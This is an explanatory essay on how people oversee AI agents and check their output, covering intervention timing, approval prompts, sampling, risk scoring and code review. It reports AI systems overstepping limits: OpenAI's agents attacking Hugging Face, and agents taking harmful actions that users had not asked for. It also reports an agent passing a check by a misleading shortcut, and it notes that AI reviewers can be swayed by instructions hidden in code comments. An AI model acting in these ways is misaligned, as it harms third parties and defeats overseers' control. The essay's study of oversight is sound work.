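In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person into a process isn't enough to provide oversight. To intervene in time, people need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Companies tend to provide a way to intervene, such as an approval button, without that knowledge, visibility or control. Passi and Singh say this can make the reviewer a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

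Properly checking even a short answer can take a long time. In one example, five cooperating AI agents were asked which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. They answered with two city names after exchanging 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take an average reader half an hour.

Checking only the answer would be faster but can miss errors in the method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent for the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent passed the test because its figures were within the accepted range. When the researchers checked its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The same shortcut could have produced a wrong result on another recording.

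Passi and Singh want organisations to give reviewers dedicated time, training and staff, and to specify who may stop a system, demand a rerun or reject a result. The advice fits both disputed cases, although their evidence comes mainly from fieldwork in a laboratory where scientists were testing agents. It shows that checking an agent takes time and expertise, but doesn't measure how many more errors reviewers would catch if organisations followed the advice.

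The World Economic Forum article adds that time and authority may not be enough if reviewers lose their skill. It gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts, gets little practice writing them, and may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The size of this loss is unknown. The article recommends regular work without the system, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot.

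There is still a case for keeping a weak human check. Passi and Singh themselves expect human oversight always to be necessary, because they regard failure as a normal part of how agents work, which better agents will make rarer but not eliminate. Even a hurried reviewer may stop an absurd result, and a cheap check doesn't have to catch much to be worthwhile. The earlier calculation for GDPval assumed that a review catches every bad output. A review that catches only a share c of them pays for itself when

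b × c × L > r

where b is again the share of outputs that are bad, L is the cost of one that gets through, and r is the cost of one review. A 20-second check by someone paid $100 an hour costs about 56 cents. If 1% of outputs are wrong and the check catches only a tenth of them, it is worth doing when an error costs more than about $560.

The calculation assumes that nobody else becomes less careful because the check exists. Suppose a firm believes its reviewers catch 90% of errors when they catch 10%. Out of every 100 errors, it expects 10 to get through, and 90 do. Because it trusts the check, the firm may use the system for more serious decisions or drop other safeguards, and end up worse off than if it had no reviewers.

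A weak check can also take away legal protection. If a company made significant decisions with no human involvement, Article 22 would clearly apply, and the people affected could ask for a person to review their case. If a reviewer has signed each decision, the people affected may first have to prove that the review was token, and the records that would show this belong to the company.

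## Supervising AI systems while they act

Finished output can wait for a reviewer, but a program that is selling shares or deleting files keeps going while its supervisor works out what it is doing. If the supervisor takes twice as long as planned, the program may finish before they can stop it.

### The intervention-time inequality

To stop a harmful action, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the stop. Supervision works only if

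n + u + d + s < h

where n, u, d and s are the times these four steps take, and h is the time from the start of the fault until the harm is done.

Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong folder of customer records and will finish in 40 seconds. Its supervisor takes 15 seconds to notice, 20 to see which folder it is, 5 to decide and 5 to stop the agent. That adds up to 45 seconds, so the records are gone. If the company has a backup that it overwrites every night, the loss doesn't become permanent for several hours, and the same supervisor is easily fast enough.

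When harm builds up gradually, h depends on how much of it is tolerable. If a fault costs g dollars a minute and a firm can bear a loss of L dollars, h is L/g minutes. A system that acts twice as fast doubles g and halves h. The left side of the inequality stays the same, or grows because the supervisor has more actions to make sense of.

### The flash crash of May 2010

This problem arose in stock markets long before it arose with AI agents. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its executive summary.

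An investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading grew busier. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas in an earlier large sale, carried out partly by hand, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

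| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. | The E-Mini falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in the E-Mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

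A trader watching the screen could have noticed the fall during those first four minutes, but understanding it was harder. In the last seconds before the pause, high-speed trading firms traded more than 27,000 contracts with one another and with others, yet ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, even though trading volume was enormous, which normally suggests plenty of buyers.

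Software detected the problem and paused trading automatically. CME Group, which runs the exchange, explains in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) that the pause triggers when waiting stop orders (instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a set level) would push trades outside a permitted range. That range was 6 index points, or about 0.6% of the price at the day's low. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. A slower safeguard, which halts trading after a 10% fall, never triggered because the Dow Jones index was down only about 9% at its worst.

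An average person reads about 20 words in five seconds, so few people can have worked out what was happening during the pause. Many of the new buy orders probably came from programs. The official report says that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew, and the pause came exactly at the day's low, but a single case can't show that the price would have kept falling without the pause. The cause of the crash is also disputed. CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts were less than 9% of the volume traded while the program ran.

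Individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini recovered, partly because of other automatic pauses. Many trading firms had programs that stopped when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. They had to consider whether the prices were data errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only a few securities. Some shares sold for a penny because so many buyers had left.

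These pauses gave each firm time to think but left the market with fewer buyers, whereas the exchange's pause stopped both buying and selling. A pause also has to apply everywhere an order can go. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders went to other exchanges, and less than two minutes later Accenture traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, which helped more in those cases than any attempt to stop the trades.

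An automatic halt splits the inequality in two. The software has to act within h, and people then have the length of the halt, P, to understand and decide, so that

u + d < P

Five seconds is hardly enough for that. CME has since used longer pauses, including several of 10 seconds during a sharp fall in December 2018. It said these let participants enter the market and prevented "even harder moves", according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that trading in S&P 500 futures outside American trading hours pauses for two minutes after a move of more than 3.5% within an hour. In two minutes, a trader can read a news report and perhaps phone a colleague.

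### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software update. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

A technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still had an old function, unused since 2003, that could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so when the market opened at 9:30 a.m., this server began sending orders repeatedly. To fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

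Knight had trouble with all four steps in the inequality:

- **Noticing.** From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the fault. Nobody had designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff did see large positions building up when the market opened.
- **Understanding.** The positions appeared in an account that also held trades from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
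- **Deciding.** Knight had no procedures telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.
- **Stopping.** One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and they began making the same error.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If Knight could have borne a loss of $50 million, h was about five minutes, and its staff took nine times as long to stop the trading. But the e-mails began 89 minutes before the first of these trades, so a proper alert would have given staff far more time than they needed.

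Knight also left the system connected while its technicians looked for the cause. A rule to disconnect first and investigate later removes u from the sum, leaving n + d + s < h. Such a rule will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. For a broker, that means delaying customers' orders, which is minor compared with a fault that may cost $10 million a minute.

Software could have applied the rule. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they had built up evenly in that one account, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

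### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study how one person can control several robots use a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that keep one person fully occupied. The same formula works for software agents:

F = r/c + 1

One person can supervise r/c + 1 agents, where r is the time an agent can run unattended and c is the time each check takes. While one agent runs, the person can check r/c others, and the added 1 is for the running agent. If agents run for 12 minutes and a check takes 4 minutes, one person can supervise 12/4 + 1 = 4 agents.

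If a faster model finishes the same work in 3 minutes, fan-out falls to 3/4 + 1 = 1.75. The person can keep one agent busy all the time and a second busy three quarters of the time. Checking still limits the person to 15 tasks an hour, so the faster model only reduces the number of agents needed for the same work.

Longer tasks, by contrast, raise fan-out. Agents that work for an hour between 4-minute checks give a fan-out of 16. If an agent that runs for 12 minutes becomes four times as fast but takes on tasks eight times as long, it will run for 24 minutes, and fan-out will rise from 4 to 7. However, longer tasks usually leave more to check. If an hour's work takes 20 minutes to check instead of 4, fan-out falls from 16 to 4. In the GDPval figures given earlier, GPT-5 worked for about 4.5 minutes and an expert's review took 109 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 1.04.

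The formula leaves out the time a supervisor needs to remember what each agent was doing. Adding two minutes per check for this would reduce the first example from 4 agents to 3. The formula also assumes that agents need attention at convenient intervals. When several stop at once, some have to wait.

A more serious omission is that nobody is watching an agent while it runs unattended. If something goes wrong just after a check, the supervisor won't notice until the next one begins, r minutes later. That check then takes c minutes, which covers understanding, deciding and stopping. The inequality becomes r + c < h. Since F equals (r + c)/c, this means

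F < h/c

A person can supervise only as many agents as they can check in the time a fault takes to do harm. If each check takes 4 minutes, supervising four agents is safe only if a fault takes more than 16 minutes to do harm. If it takes 10 minutes, the limit is two agents, even if each could usefully run for longer. According to the company figures given earlier, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers run at least 16 agents at once. With 4-minute checks, an error by one of those agents could continue for over an hour before the researcher checks it. Automatic limits and alerts allow one person to supervise more agents, because the person no longer has to find every fault by looking.

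### Approval prompts

Programmers already supervise agents every day, and Anthropic has published data on how users of Claude Code do it. In its original default setting, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The agent waits for the answer, so even a slow supervisor can stop a harmful action before it begins. The check fails only if the person approves something harmful.

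Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Since most commands are harmless, neither figure proves that people have stopped reading the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though many of those rejections may concern preferences rather than danger.

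A study paid for by Anthropic replaced one prompt in each of 1,053 testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check, in which a model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Both the testers and the check caught 137 of the commands. The check also blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the check had allowed.

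Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like automation bias growing with repetition, although each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a result that favours its automatic check. Even so, if people caught several times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss many.

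Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

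Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules are so broad that they allow almost anything. Anthropic has since been making the automatic check the default. The check returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

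### Interruptions

Users can also let an agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people do both more often as they gain experience. Newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

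Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching for trouble, rather than simply supervising less. The Decoder read the same data more sceptically, reporting that experienced users give the AI more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since interruptions nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without one.

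The reasons for interrupting weaken Anthropic's case somewhat. When a model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, users thought the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If about a third of interruptions were corrections at every level of experience, users corrected the agent in under 2% of turns at first and about 3% later.

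Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The figures count interruptions per turn, not per minute, so they would rise if experienced users had longer turns. They also describe experienced users as a group, so they don't show whether those who switch off approvals are the ones who interrupt. Settling the question would take another test with planted errors, this time measuring how often people stop an agent already running.

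The time available varies widely. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so the user has less than that to go through all four steps. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes. They are more likely to check occasionally, which lengthens n, or to read the result at the end, which is review rather than supervision.

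Supervising this way is reasonable when the user can undo the agent's work. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so h is often hours or days. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an e-mail to a customer, for example). But an agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

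Close supervision also seems to become rarer as the work gets harder. In the same data, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Agents partly make up for the drop in supervision by stopping to ask questions, which Claude Code does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking reduces n to almost zero, but only for problems that the agent detects.

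If people were catching as few dangerous commands as the testers did, requiring fewer approvals may not reduce protection much. For work that is slow to do harm or easy to undo, people can watch the system and interrupt it instead of approving commands in advance. An action that takes effect immediately and can't be reversed has to be checked beforehand, by a person or a program.

### The Hugging Face incident

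From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, about nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely cause, according to its incident report.

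One person could not have kept up with 1,200 agents. Checking each agent once for four minutes would take 80 hours without a break, longer than the attack lasted. Spending ten seconds on each message or file would take more than 190 hours. A team of 20 could check every agent once in four hours, but they would need a reason to start checking.

The attack lasted three days, far longer than the 15 seconds in which the E-Mini fell 1.7%. Once people know that their agents are attacking another company, they can decide within minutes to disconnect them, so an alert that reached the right person on the first day would have left two days to act. The published dates show that OpenAI took three times as long to identify its agents as the agents took to carry out the attack, though they don't show when anyone at the company first had a sign of trouble.

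## Ways to check more without more reviewers

If an expert reviews every output in full, review time limits how much an AI system can speed up the work. To go faster, people have to read less of the output or start from output that has already passed other checks. Most recent evidence on how to do this comes from software engineering, but methods from auditing and mathematics also apply.

### Sampling

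A reviewer who can't read everything can check a random sample. As with comprehension audits, the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the share of faulty outputs and n is the number checked. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number. The answer is always close to 3/f.

| Share of outputs with a fault | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at 10 minutes per check |
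|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |

The size of the batch hardly affects how many reports a reviewer needs to read, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample. A firm with 100,000 reports can check 299 in 50 hours, whereas reading them all would take nearly 17,000. Sampling saves less time with small batches. If 3 reports out of 300 are faulty, the reviewer has to read 189 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the faulty ones.

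The table assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who misses 30% of them, as people did with rare targets in the visual-search experiments, needs 427 checks instead of 299. Sampling also leaves most faults in place. If 1% of the 100,000 reports are faulty, the sample will contain about three of the faulty reports, and about 997 will remain outside it. The firm can use the sample to estimate how often the system goes wrong, then decide whether to fix the system or review the whole batch.

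Sampling works badly for rare, serious mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the reports contain a mistake that costs $100, and another 10 contain one that costs $1 million. The 10 serious mistakes account for $10 million of the $10.1 million total cost, but a sample of 299 reports has only a 3% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 26,000 reports, and would still find only two or three of the ten on average.

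Financial auditors make their samples more likely to include large invoices by giving every dollar, rather than every invoice, an equal chance of selection. A $100,000 invoice is then 1,000 times as likely to be in the sample as a $100 one. Auditors need to know the amounts beforehand, so the method can't find a debt that the company left out of its books. It is also hard to apply to AI-written code, because nobody knows in advance how much harm a faulty line will cause.

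### Sorting by risk

A risk score is an estimate of how much harm a failure would do, or at least of how likely a serious failure is, so that people can spend their time on the most dangerous outputs. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that lets some code changes go ahead without human review. Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the average size of a change roughly doubled, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

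A machine-learning model scores each change for how likely it is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. A random 10% would catch only 10% of them, so using the score makes each review about six times as productive. But the other 40% of changes that cause incidents are not flagged, and reviewing the flagged changes more carefully won't prevent those incidents. The score is also likely to be least reliable for serious failures, because there are few past examples to train the model on.

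RADAR therefore uses other checks as well as the score. Most changes have to satisfy fixed rules about which code they touch, pass automatic tests and get approval from a language model. To approve a change, the language model must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and these changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR is meant for low-risk changes, which would probably have caused few incidents under human review too. The rates also include over 200,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge itself, and people may have caught faults in some of those.

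Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. Meta could test whether RADAR reviews as well as a person does by sending a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and comparing the results. The company also loosened the threshold so that the safest half of changes could qualify, instead of the safest quarter. The paper reports no loss of safety, but it gives only overall rates for the whole period, which could hide a difference between the periods before and after the threshold was loosened.

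The median time a change spent waiting for review and being reviewed was 35% lower with RADAR, a speed ratio of about 1.5. The paper's figure for the median time to close a change, a reduction of "over 330%", is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can comment on a change within minutes, so the author can fix simple faults before a colleague looks at it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and received survey answers from 2,590 others. Of the survey respondents, 82% had used AI to review code. Most said it made reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

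Yet 56% of respondents said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and only 22% said it had become easier. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used AI review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not (a correlation of 0.16).

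A more likely explanation than AI review making things worse is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee had built a review agent because code reviews could have filled an eight-hour day. The tools may also save time on each review, but not enough to offset the growing number of changes. A reviewer who becomes 1.5 times as fast but receives twice as many changes needs a third more time than before. The respondents also judged their own speed, which METR's first trial showed developers can badly misjudge.

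People also have to check the AI reviewer. Of the respondents, 54% said its comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had relied on it too much and reviewed too little themselves.

On GitHub, AI review may even have increased the amount of work that reaches people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 project maintainers who started using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each.

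Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept rising. Most of these bots were programs that follow fixed rules, not AI agents. Xu and colleagues suggest that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more. But the tool may not have caused the whole increase, because maintainers chose when to adopt it and had more reason to do so if they expected a busy period.

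At any given moment, people's changes that Copilot had reviewed were about 4% more likely to merge than changes it had not reviewed, while bots' changes it had reviewed were about 21% less likely to. The second figure is weak evidence of Copilot's effect, because the comparison group includes changes written by people, and bots' changes may merge more slowly anyway.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose a model makes 100 errors while writing a program and can recognise 80 of them when it rereads the code. If it checks its own work, it will remove those 80 before submitting the program. A second copy of the model may then find none of the remaining 20, even though it would catch 80% of the errors in a test on unchecked code. The second copy would probably find a few, because a model's answers vary between runs. But a reviewing model's test score can still greatly overstate the share of errors it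 will find in code that a similar model has already checked.

A team can measure how often two models miss the same errors by planting known errors and counting how many both fail to catch. Even very different models will make the same mistake if they rely on the same wrong instruction. For example, if a specification allows refunds for 30 days but the customer's contract allows them for 60, code that follows the specification will look correct to any reviewer, human or AI, who sees only the specification.

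AI reviewers, unlike human ones, are also vulnerable to instructions hidden in code comments that tell them to approve a change. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues for replacing most human code review with AI, but acknowledges this risk and says no defence fully solves it. The paper also concedes that a model may overlook the kind of security hole it tends to create. It recommends using several independent agents, possibly built on different models, and specialised models for security.

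### Specifications, rules and tests

People can also do more of their work before the AI system writes anything, by specifying exactly what they want and turning their standards into automatic checks. If a programmer spends two hours writing a check that saves reviewers one minute per change, the team recovers those two hours after 120 changes and saves another minute on every change after that.

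*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) draws on interviews with five software practitioners to describe "layered supervision". Written specifications and instructions guide the AI system before it starts, automatic checks test what it produces, and people judge the rest. One interviewee estimated that two thirds of the time now went into refining specifications. Another said that if a rule matters, an automatic check must enforce it. A check can block any code that breaks the rule, whereas a model may ignore a written instruction or follow an outdated one.

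The interviewees also said that automatic checks often miss designs that don't suit the rest of the system or that nobody will be able to maintain. One interviewee had seen code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". On another interviewee's project, AI-written changes piled up for several months without enough review, and the team had to scrap and rebuild a substantial feature.

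Five interviews can show that people work this way, but not how common or effective it is, and one interviewee is a co-author of the paper. In an accompanying survey of 50 graduates of one Swiss university, 13 used files of standing instructions for their AI tools and 6 followed a structured sequence from requirements to design to tasks. The study did not measure faults or working time. The extra planning seems to have replaced time once spent writing code, so it is unclear how much review time it saved. One interviewee doubted that his team's methods would work on old, inconsistent code.

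### Machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof can replace testing and much of the reading, if someone can state exactly what they want to prove. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI writes the statement and then a proof, often as short commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", which Lean expands into a complete formal proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

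Reviewers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the kernel checks every proof by the same rules. They still have to check that the proof has no gaps and relies on no unexpected assumptions. Lean lets authors leave a placeholder where a step is missing, but it displays a warning when they do, and a command lists every axiom that a finished theorem depends on.

The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a bank wants to prove that withdrawals never push an account below zero, and someone writes the balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, so the theorem holds however much the customer withdraws. The proof is valid, but the bank's software could still allow an overdraft. A sorting program that always returns an empty list also meets a requirement that its output be in order,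 so the statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because any conclusion follows from them. A theorem about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 5 is true whatever it claims, since there are no such numbers. A reader would see this at once in a short statement, but a contradiction spread over several pages of definitions is much harder to notice.

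In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If an expert needed a 40-hour week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take nearly 29,000 hours. If every manuscript had a Lean proof, the expert would only need to check the statements and their definitions. At an hour per manuscript, that would take 722 hours. Someone still has to follow the whole argument in manuscripts without a formal proof, which OpenAI says could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians also have to judge whether a result is new or important, because Lean doesn't check that.

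Few kinds of office work have an exact definition of success. Lean could confirm that a spreadsheet's formulas follow a stated rule, but not that a report gives a fair account of its sources.

### Limiting what arrives

The simplest way to protect reviewers is to send them less to review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% of respondents said they now saw oversized changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. Some teams block changes above a certain size, and 18% of respondents had used such a limit or seen one in use.

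Splitting a large change makes each part easier to understand but doesn't reduce the total amount of code. It may not shorten the wait much either. In the GitHub data of Xu and colleagues, doubling the number of added lines was associated with only about a 7% lower chance of merging at any given moment. If size was the cause, cutting a change in half would speed up each half only slightly, and reviewers would have two changes to review. A size limit helps more if it makes authors leave out unneeded code.

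Another approach is to make authors responsible for reviewing their own code changes before submitting them. When Newman and colleagues asked which measures other than AI review had helped most, this was the most common choice, with 27% of respondents putting it in their top two. Giving reviewers more context about the purpose of a change came next, with 26%. One interviewee said that when authors were asked about a choice in their code, they would reply, "AI just did this and I left it like that".

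An author's check also takes human time, but authors should know what they wanted, so they may work faster than a colleague. They can still misunderstand the task or vouch for code they haven't read, which comprehension audits would try to detect. The survey shows which measures people found helpful, but not whether fewer faults got through.

Caps limit the number of submissions directly. In the queue described earlier, cutting arrivals from 9.5 a day to 8 would shorten the average time from two days to half a day. But if authors hold back their changes until the next day, the waiting just moves from the reviewer's queue to theirs. The total wait gets shorter only if they drop some changes.

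Meta caps the number of changes a day from many of its automated sources of code. Adams and colleagues report caps of 10 to 2,000 changes a day for each set of standing instructions that its coding agent follows. Changes made under a set of instructions can be merged without human review only if the set has gone 60 days without causing an incident and few of its changes have been reverted or rejected. If the set later starts producing bad changes, the cap limits how many can be merged in a day. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the caps from that of RADAR's other safeguards.

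Open-source projects have less control over what outsiders send them, but they can change the incentives. In January 2026 cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports of security faults. Xu and colleagues say low-quality AI-generated reports had taken up much of the maintainers' attention and produced few useful findings. Ending the rewards should discourage people who send many weak reports in the hope that one will pay, but it also gives skilled researchers less reason to look for real faults. Xu and colleagues mention the case only as background and give no figures for what happened next.

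### The dispute over ending human code review

Monperrus argues that human review of every change is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it, and authors often wait more than a day for comments. Earlier research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep errors. When agents write the code, Monperrus expects people to approve whatever looks right, so review would give a false sense of safety and still delay the work. AI would review routine changes, and people would still review high-risk changes, new designs, and code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

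The growth in silent approvals that He and colleagues found supports the claim that reviewers can't keep up. The evidence that agents can replace them is weaker. *The End of Code Review* is a position paper with no new data, and it relies heavily on agents' success at repairing faults that someone has already reported, whereas a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has reported. If human reviewers rarely catch deep errors, agents have a lower standard to meet, but that doesn't show that agents catch those errors.

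Some companies go further than Monperrus proposes. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code. But guidelines from the Debian open-source project and from OWASP, which publishes security advice, require human review of every change.

People who want to keep human review often argue that a program can't take responsibility for the harm it causes, so a person must. They also point out that reviewers learn how the software works, which someone needs to know when it fails. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues called review the main way of understanding what was happening in the product.

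Someone who approves code without reading it doesn't understand it and can't usefully take responsibility for it. This is more likely to happen when a company requires approval for every change but doesn't limit the number of changes. The argument from responsibility therefore also supports giving each reviewer fewer changes. Monperrus agrees that some decisions need an accountable person, so the disagreement is mainly about how many decisions do.

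The answer depends partly on how many faults people catch that AI reviewers miss. In the test that Anthropic paid for, people refused only 6 dangerous commands that the automatic check had allowed. Adams and colleagues write that experts examined every incident involving changes that RADAR had reviewed, and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Both results come from companies that build such tools, and neither shows what a reviewer who had enough time and knew the code well would have caught.

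Public records of code review don't show clearly whether AI improves or damages it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of practitioners' articles and online discussions. They conclude that the effect depends on the expertise of the people involved and on how the team organises the work. In public GitHub data, they also found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human-written level of about 14% by early 2026.

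For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it, so the apparent return to normal oversight may be only partial. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. In either case, the developer can take responsibility for the code, but no second person has looked at it.
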